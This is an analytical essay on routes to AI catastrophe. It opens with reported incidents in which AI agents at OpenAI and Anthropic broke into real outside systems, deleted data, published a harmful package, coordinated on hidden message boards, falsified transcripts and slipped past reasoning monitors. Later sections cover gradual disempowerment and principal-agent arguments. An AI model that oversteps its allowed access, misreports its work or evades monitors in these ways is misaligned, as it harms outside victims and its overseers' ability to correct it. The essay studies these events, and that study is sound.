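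Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which one did.

The findings on concealment are mixed. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent falsified parts of them, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. The agents aimed this tampering at a scorer they imagined. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were the bland, misleading descriptions they wrote for harmful submissions to Hugging Face.

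The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents, whose errors they sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page account, which Wijk and colleagues had not seen.

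The agents' behavior supports the early steps of the single-agent argument. They were persistent, and training had not given them the goals OpenAI wanted. Two thirds of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Their behavior gives much less support to the idea of a system biding its time, since they wanted a passing grade. But some of them set up experiments that could only help other agents after their own runs had ended, and caring about what happens afterwards is one of Carlsmith's conditions for scheming.

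### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, and the company found a fourth incident in August. The four incidents involved seven runs, each by one Claude model working alone for 10 to 34 hours. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open.

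The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name, and downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck.

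Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the situation was real.

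In July Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures by a model that believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now describes two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

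This is a weaker kind of misalignment than Bostrom's argument needs, but it also counts against the promotion argument. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of anything this severe. The tests could miss it without any model deceiving the testers, because the testers had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

### Alignment, security or management

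Anthropic's own assessment and much of what Wijk and colleagues found support those who blame misalignment. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. The worry is that more capable agents will learn to reason covertly, making later incidents harder to detect.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject this view. They argue that a truly general intelligence would reconsider its plan when events showed it to be absurd, whereas language models only continue a plot already under way. They see the incidents as evidence of the limits of AI's generality. But some agents at Hugging Face did ask whether the attack was ethical, and most of those continued anyway. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right that AI systems lack this ability to reconsider,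 a system can do a great deal of damage without it.

Security specialists tend to blame the incidents on poor containment. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying to both camps in September, also see the incidents as primarily a security problem. They object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, as if its existence led to an endless list of dangers. They would rather name specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

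One case is hard to explain as a containment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Most of what firms want from AI agents requires access to real systems, so a lender can't protect itself by isolating its agent.

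The third explanation is that the companies ran their tests badly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26 and were already leaving one another messages there. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations, wiped the messages and approved a restart on July 7. By the next evening agents had set up a new message board. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so these events can't show who knew what, but it is hard to believe the company had no warning. At Anthropic, none of the prompts said which systems were off limits, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting a "failure of operational security".

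These explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. A sealed environment, agents that declined to take part, or managers who waited another week would each have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The important disagreement is over which of these will still work on more capable systems, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which suggests that alignment can improve. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies tightened containment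 quickly after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

### One agent or many?

The single-agent view includes a group of copies acting as one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem better described as an organization, although about 95 per cent of them were copies of one research model. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that they "built an organization". The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own scores, and sometimes put heavy pressure on reluctant ones.

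The agents acted more like a group than a single mind. They overwrote one another's work and got into disputes over it. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages to prove who was giving orders. One abandoned a risky experiment to protect its own result. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. When the chief coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face, other agents were already running the attack.

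The agents were numerous and had no single leader who could be removed to stop them. They were also close to being a single agent, which is a problem for anyone relying on one agent to check another. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. In a human organisation of that size, somebody would probably have told an outsider. A few of the agents at Hugging Face did warn about something they had seen, such as an exposed private key, but they posted the warnings on the message board. A lender would face the same problem if its auditing software ran on the same model as its lending software. The investigators faced it too, because they used one of the two models involved in the attack to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them.

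## The case that gradual automation removes people from control

People who fear gradual disempowerment think that people could lose control of firms and states even if no AI agent ever acted against its developer's intentions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. They expect this because at each step somebody would have a good reason to hand one more task to AI. Kulveit and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in January 2025. They published a conference version that July, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in a format meant for arguments rather than experiments. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch had already described parts of the process.

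### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano points out that machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly. Software can learn by trial and error which messages get a voter to choose a candidate, but not whether that candidate would help create the society the voter wants, because that outcome can't be measured soon enough. Likewise, a police force can use AI to reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. Organisations already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to increase this imbalance by searching through far more ways to improve the measurements.

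At the lending firm, the rule-writing agent can measure within months whether borrowers repay. But it may take ten years to become clear whether a loan left a household better off, and nobody reports that to the lender.

Christiano expects that people will at first notice when a measure stops tracking what they care about, and will replace it. As the systems grow more complicated, people will need AI to help replace the measures, and that AI will also work towards something measurable. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

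The same post contains a more violent story, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well because doing so helps them gain it. Much of this story fits the single-agent view, except that the systems are spread across the whole economy. It can also end quietly, when military leaders give an order to a largely automated force and nothing happens. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said people might be unable to take work back from a collective system much more powerful than they are, because they would have no alternative to it and because it could stop them.

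### The production web

Critch's 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a scenario in which companies adopt software to help managers run their staff, and it turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Eventually they can supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. The firms give their workers generous retirement packages and sell the public an abundance of cheap goods.

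Regulators struggle to follow what the firms are doing, and because goods are so cheap, it is hard to show in court that consumers have been harmed. In one variant, some people ask their governments to shut down the web of firms. That would require a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them, so the web keeps running. It gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

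Critch tells several versions of this story, all with the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, and the banks either fall behind or automate themselves. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since the group keeps going if one person wanders off, and it matters little who leads. If the lending firm's board refused to automate its rule-writing, a cheaper lender might take its customers, and automated lending would grow anyway.

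Critch tells his story three times with the same ending, which shows what he expects but isn't evidence that competition would produce that ending. His automated firms are also defective from the start, because training has given them opaque objectives that only loosely amount to "maximizing production". Christiano likewise presents his scenarios as what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues drop this assumption and argue that people could lose influence even if each system followed its instructions, though other researchers dispute this claim.

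### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all work for their own benefit, and because the buyer has money, usually from doing useful work for somebody else. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that has written a guide to the problem, supports this claim with the fact that the human population has grown and people have become richer and live longer.

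Someone who thinks institutions already serve a small elite will reject this starting point. If they are right, people have less left to lose, but that doesn't make further losses less likely.

The second claim is that both explicit and implicit influence keep institutions aligned. Most of the argument rests on implicit influence, which people have only as long as institutions need them. If a government respects elections partly because workers could otherwise strike, taxpayers could hide their income and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, then automating these people's work would make voters easier to ignore, even under the same constitution. But if explicit influence is nearly all that keeps institutions aligned, automation would leave the main protection in place, because citizens who lost their jobs could still vote and parliaments could still pass laws about AI.

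Kulveit and colleagues favour the latter picture. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and soldiers, and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who showed how much tax collection depends on people paying willingly. Their main example of what happens when this dependence weakens is states that rely on oil revenue. They also say that implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. If so, their most important premise has never been tested directly.

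Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them almost nothing. Conversely, many states treat pensioners well although few of them work. Pensioners vote, and their children pay taxes, so it is hard to say which kind of influence protects them.

### Fewer workers in the economy

The third claim is that both kinds of influence shrink as institutions rely less on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues use figures for the United States in which consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI might take over those too, and then wages would no longer supply most of the money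 consumers spend.

Competition gives firms a reason to remove people from decisions. If an AI system makes faster and better decisions, a lender that insists on human approval pays more for worse results. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they believe that safety also helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded. The cautious Waymo did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is good evidence that a market with some regulation can reward careful automation, but not that careful companies keep people in the job, since Waymo's cars have no driver.

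A firm can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers that run it, whereas a loan officer needs years of experience. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to a gap in regulation. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but software carries few comparable costs. They go too far when they write that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024, and that most high-risk industries have rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. But such rules, including those on safe lending, don't remove the tax advantage of replacing staff with software.

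Another pressure is falling investment in human skill, which can start before AI is good enough to do the work. If young people expect AI to take over lending, few of them will train as loan officers, and firms won't pay to train them. Ten years later, firms have to use AI because too few people know how to do the job.

A government that watched only wages could be falsely reassured for years as automation advanced. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues borrow from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

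### Fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials

States need money, force and people to apply the law. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies' profits, a government has less reason to educate its citizens and help them find productive work. If drones and surveillance software replace soldiers and police officers, the government no longer has to worry that those soldiers and officers will refuse an order or side with their families. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, the rules may become so complicated that citizens can't use them without AI.

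Governments want to automate because they fear falling behind rival states and want cheaper, faster administration. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, as long as somebody controls them, would not take bribes, build up a following or object on grounds of conscience. Having officials who never object on grounds of conscience would benefit a ruler at everyone else's expense.

The argument about force is the most troubling. Citizens who lose influence over taxation can still protest, and rulers have always had to consider the possibility of a revolt. A state that can predict and suppress unrest without human help removes this last resort for correcting all its other mistakes. The argument about taxes is less clear, because a government that lives on AI companies' profits would depend on the companies' owners. Influence would pass from many people to a few, which would be bad for democracy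 but would still leave people in charge.

### Culture with fewer people in it

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold and spread it, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a successful belief could be.

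AI could weaken this limit because it can take part at every stage. It already makes songs, images and essays, and it selects what people see through recommendations and summaries. It is also increasingly part of the audience, since AI systems read what other systems write and developers train new models on it. Ideas could then spread because machines handle them easily, whether or not they benefit people.

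Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot early in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can pass between AI systems through public text. But people noticed the pattern, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

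The cultural part of the argument is harder to assess than the rest, because nobody can count the people who shape a society's values the way a lender can count its loan officers. People also want much of what AI offers in their cultural lives. Someone with an endlessly patient AI companion may feel less lonely and see no loss of influence.

### Bad incentives and feedback loops

The fourth claim is close to Christiano's worry about measurement. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than employees did. A loan officer paid per loan might still feel uneasy about lending to someone who plainly can't repay. If the firm gives an AI agent the same target, that unease may no longer prevent such loans.

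Kulveit and colleagues also argue that trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. People often hope that states will restrain markets and that public opinion will restrain states, but the paper argues that these connections carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes.

A similar loop could start with the lending firm. It and its rivals save $100 million a year by automating, and they spend some of this on lobbying for a law that lets them refuse applicants without human review. The law allows them to cut more loan officers, which leaves the officers' union with less money to oppose the next proposal. The government also collects less tax from wages and more from lenders' profits, so ministers listen more carefully when the lenders ask for another change.

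Whether this loop runs away depends on how much each round yields. If every new law saves the lenders 40 per cent of what the previous round saved, their total savings approach

100 + 40 + 16 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ $167 million a year,

and the process fades out. If each round saves as much as the one before, it continues until nobody is left to replace. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that such loops exist, but they don't estimate how strong they are. The tobacco companies' loop did weaken in the end, when many governments restricted smoking.

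Attempts to repair one institution can also make people rely more on another. The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The state would then depend less on its citizens, who would rely on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues think this could turn an economic problem into a political one. This is a serious objection to relying on payments alone, though people with a guaranteed income may still be better able to defend their rights than people without one.

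### From less influence to no influence

The sixth claim is that people end up disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while having less and less influence over what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within the states around them even though modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences. In the absolute form, people struggle to get even food, energy or housing, although the economy as a whole looks rich.

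Chin and colleagues describe a similar distinction that the philosopher Adam Bales draws between disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future, and incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get things worth having. Bales also lists domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, as in the scenarios of the single-agent view.

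Relative disempowerment doesn't automatically become absolute. What people can afford depends on the size of the economy (Y), the share of it that reaches them (s) and the price of necessities compared with other goods (p). The amount of necessities they can buy is

sY / p.

Suppose the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Their income rises by two thirds, from 60 to 100, even though they have far less economic influence. But if necessities triple in price because data centres compete for the same land and energy, people can buy only 33 units of them, down from 60.

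So people would go from relative to absolute disempowerment only if the price of necessities rose faster than their income. Kulveit and colleagues say this might happen because AI could use land and energy more profitably than people do, and because markets might stop maintaining supply chains that serve only poor customers. But cheap AI labour could also make food and power cheaper to produce. Kulveit and colleagues don't forecast which effect would be larger. A government could also reserve land and energy for people if it still wanted to.

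Owning shares or land might protect people for a time. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's warning that ownership does not preserve power through rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But few aristocrats starved, so this example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

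Extinction requires still more, because a very rich economy could probably feed everyone with a tiny share of its output. Everyone would die only if people lost even that share, or if industry made the planet unlivable, as it does in Critch's production web scenario. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50 per cent, with pollution, exhausted resources and war as possible causes. This is one researcher's judgement, and the arguments about jobs, taxes and culture come nowhere near establishing such a high figure.

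*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. It adds that depending on AI need not lead to either. For example, people depend on electricity grids that few of them understand, but they can still vote to change how the grids operate.

People disagree about whether this outcome would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely these scenarios are, and mentions that people might flourish under benevolent AI management, or might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they regard as worthy successors. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider an unwanted loss of control an enormous loss, even if people lived comfortably. Economics can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much people's ability to choose their own future matters.

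### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had proposed another gradual route to catastrophe a year earlier. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

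Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system planned any of this, and a society without the earlier damage might have survived the blackout.

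Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be irreversible.

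Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may work better than ever while needing people less. Stronger power grids and better cybersecurity would reduce the risk of the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little to preserve anyone's influence over an efficient automated state. Both accounts assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes.

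### Where the tool view disagrees

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that harms that build up across society deserve more attention. But they object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, while their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They think people cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, and that the harms are serious but unlikely to be existential.

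The objection about hostile actors works less well against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on attackers and also blames people and institutions following their own incentives. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about who ends up with the influence. If a company automates and its workers lose their bargaining power, Narayanan and Kapoor expect its owners and managers to gain what the workers lost. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose influence too. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI system's strategy, after which the share price plummets because the system's plan was much better. The directors still have formal authority, but they are no longer willing to accept the losses that come with using it.

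Both views could be right for a time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI agents working alone. During that period, influence would mostly move from some people to others, as the tool view predicts. So evidence that people with AI are gaining power over people without it would fit either view.

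Kulveit and colleagues can largely accept two of the tool view's four claims: that present-day AI is a tool, and that risks arise when people deploy it. The second claim fits their argument, which is entirely about deployment. They would add only that the people who could intervene at each stage often have a financial reason not to.

The argument that gradual automation removes people from control contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that control will stay mostly with "people and organizations". Grouping the two makes sense as long as people run the organisations, but a fully automated lender could keep firm control of its loans, money and lobbying while no person had much say in any of them. Their forecast doesn't extend far ahead, so the contradiction is sharpest if people lose control within the next few decades. Their confidence that the harms will stop short of catastrophe is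 also hard to reconcile with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that powerful technologies have unpredictable effects on society. If nobody can predict these effects from the technology, it is difficult to know in advance how bad they can get.

Both sides want people to keep control, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Kulveit and colleagues think it requires major changes in society, international coordination and new fundamental research, and they write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome they fear. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of the most critical ones, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Firms gain more from evading a rule the more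 it costs them, and a country that gives up growth to keep people in charge may fall behind countries that don't.

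## Whether control can be lost when every AI does what its user asks

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of firms and states even if every AI system followed its instructions. An obvious reply is that a company director or a voter with a loyal and very capable AI could ask it where current trends are leading. The AI would warn them that they were losing influence and suggest ways to keep it. Hardly anyone wants to be powerless, so most people would presumably take the advice.

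Greenblatt raised this objection soon after the paper appeared, and Tom Davidson develops it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages once AI could do all the work, but argues that they would still own the companies and receive the income as profit. He finds it hard to see how political leaders and the heads of the top AI companies could lose power, because there are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and each could have a truthful assistant far cleverer than any human adviser. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite loyal AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

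Davidson offers this objection as a rough guess after a couple of days with the paper. Even if he is right, the people who keep their influence would mostly be those who already have wealth or office. Everyone else could still lose influence to them, which he considers a serious danger in itself.

### Deciding and owning

One of Kulveit's co-authors answered Greenblatt by imagining two competing groups. Both ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but one insists that its people stay in charge. The co-author expects the group without that condition to win. Greenblatt replied that people can stay in charge without slowing anything down if they let the AI run the business as it likes and keep the right to decide what happens to the profits.

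This works only as long as owning something gives people power over it. The shareholders of a fully automated lender couldn't follow its decisions and might not know its lending rules. They could replace the AI agent only if they could judge whether another would do better. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would keep formal authority but rely on the agent's interests staying closely aligned with their own (α close to 1).

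Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that ownership will keep giving people control. Co-author David Duvenaud pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads. Kulveit adds that the British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. This history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it gives much less reason to think that rulers won't notice when they are losing power.

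Kulveit's better answer is about whose orders an institution's AI would follow. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up signing whatever it drafts. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved a long way towards dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't see what was happening and change the AI's goals. Some might try, but a minister probably couldn't change the AI's instructions alone, just as a minister can't rewrite the tax code alone.

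People also have to ask about long-term control. A board under pressure will ask how to beat its rivals this year, and may never ask who will be running the company in twenty years. Davidson tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and companies supply it. People who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. It is debatable whether the flattering AI counts as loyal, since it pleases its users but doesn't serve their interests.

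### An advocate for everyone

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects loyal AI to bargain for people as well as warn them. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were easy. It rarely is, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI advocate that does all this in seconds. If a factory's owner wanted to pollute more, the advocates of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

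Advocates could help the lending firm's applicants too. In the ten days it takes the firm's auditors to find one wrongful refusal, the applicants' advocates could compare cases and find about fifty, all involving the same unusual kind of income. The applicants could then complain together, which would give them more explicit influence even if the lender didn't need anyone's work.

The idea already has some official support. Obadia (2026) describes a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, that is based on AI agents acting as people's "faithful representatives".

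Krier acknowledges that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs cash. Borrowers could lose influence in the same way. Suppose they have a right to human review when a loan is refused, and the lender offers $50 to anyone who gives it up. Borrowers who are short of money tell their AI advocates to accept. After a few years hardly anyone has the right any more, even though every AI has done what its user asked.

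Krier leaves such starting points to democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and prohibit catastrophic risks, and suggests vouchers so that poor people can afford a good advocate. The harder problem, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that nobody outside a government can enforce its promise not to abuse its power. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records would discourage abuse. They might, but only if officials can't turn the audits off.

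Kulveit has replied to proposals for personal AI advocates that companies and governments will have AI representatives too, and can pay for more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent sometimes beats them. That limit on the company's advantage disappears if it can buy a much more capable AI. Its agents can also share one goal and all their information, while the advocates of thousands of individuals first have to agree on what they want. Kulveit still thinks personal advocates are worth having.

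Krier expects advocates to become cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because having the better advocate matters a great deal in a lawsuit or negotiation, whereas a phone call works just as well if the other person has a better phone. One of Kulveit's co-authors is unsure about the underlying question of whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

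People may not get loyal advocates. Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, since users can abandon one that serves somebody else. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) points to "shadow principals" such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose aims may shape an agent without its user knowing. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that agents owned by the dominant technology companies will deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It calls for open standards, and for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own. So even Kapoor, one of the main proponents of the tool view, evidently doesn't think loyal AI will arrive without help from governments.

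### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists have studied loyalty for decades through principal-agent theory, in which a principal, such as a client or an employer, relies on an agent who knows more and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to groups of AI agents when both conditions hold. The resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what happens is called agency loss.

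Suppose a lender wants to hire a valuer for a job that is worth 10 to the lender. The job costs the valuer either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and only the valuer knows which. If the lender offers 8, the valuer always accepts and the lender gains 2. If it offers 4, the valuer accepts half the time and the lender gains 3 on average, so it offers 4. A lender that knew the cost would pay exactly that and gain 6 or 2, an average of 4. The lender therefore gains 1 less on average because it doesn't know the cost. It never does worse than zero, because it can always decline to hire anyone.

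In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used the economics literature on delegation to argue against Christiano's account of people losing control to systems that pursue measurable goals. Hanson reads that account as predicting catastrophic agency failure, and knows of nothing in the literature that supports such a prediction. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, results are noisier, an agent is harder to replace, or agents can easily coordinate, but Hanson does not include an agent's intelligence in his list of these factors.

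This is a useful check on careless claims that clever agents will outwit the people they work for. But economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, so we can learn little from them about what happens when there is one. In these models, the principal usually knows every action the agent might take, even if she can't see which one it chooses, whereas a far more capable AI might do something she had never thought of. The models also tend to assume that courts and rivals will stop an agent from keeping the principal's money, and that the principal can stop using the agent. A lender that no longer employs anyone who can judge a loan application can't easily stop using its AI. Agency loss also covers only what the principal loses, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan.

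Some of Hanson's own factors suggest that AI agents will be hard to manage. For example, copies of one model may coordinate easily, as they did at Hugging Face. Other factors suggest the opposite, since a company can replace one copy with another and test a system thousands of times before using it.

The theory also gives firms one reason to keep people involved. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can let either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but a person without the authority to decide will put less effort into learning the facts. If the principal needs that effort, she is more likely to let the person decide, and may even spend less on making the AI reliable. A lender might do the same if it still wanted officers who understood lending, but it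 would lose this reason once it no longer needed their knowledge.

If every AI is perfectly loyal, its goals don't conflict with its user's, so this theory predicts no agency loss between them. Any loss of control must then come from how users deal with one another.

### Two firms and a penalty

Imagine that two lenders each decide whether to keep human review of their loans. Their yearly earnings depend on what both of them do.

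| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns 3 more by dropping review if B keeps it, and 2 more if B drops it too. A loyal AI that considered only its own firm's earnings this year would therefore advise either firm to drop review. It could truthfully add that if both firms did so, each would earn 8 instead of the 10 they could have earned by keeping it. But a firm that heeded this warning and kept review while the other dropped it would earn 6.

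Davidson would say that the firms meet every year and can therefore cooperate. Suppose each promises to keep review until the other drops it, and then to drop it for good. If a firm values next year's earnings at a fraction δ of this year's, it does best to keep the promise when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 8δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. Firms that expect to stay in business would usually meet this condition. However, each must also be able to see whether the other has kept its promise. A rival whose officers confirm 200 files a day without reading them still has human review on paper.

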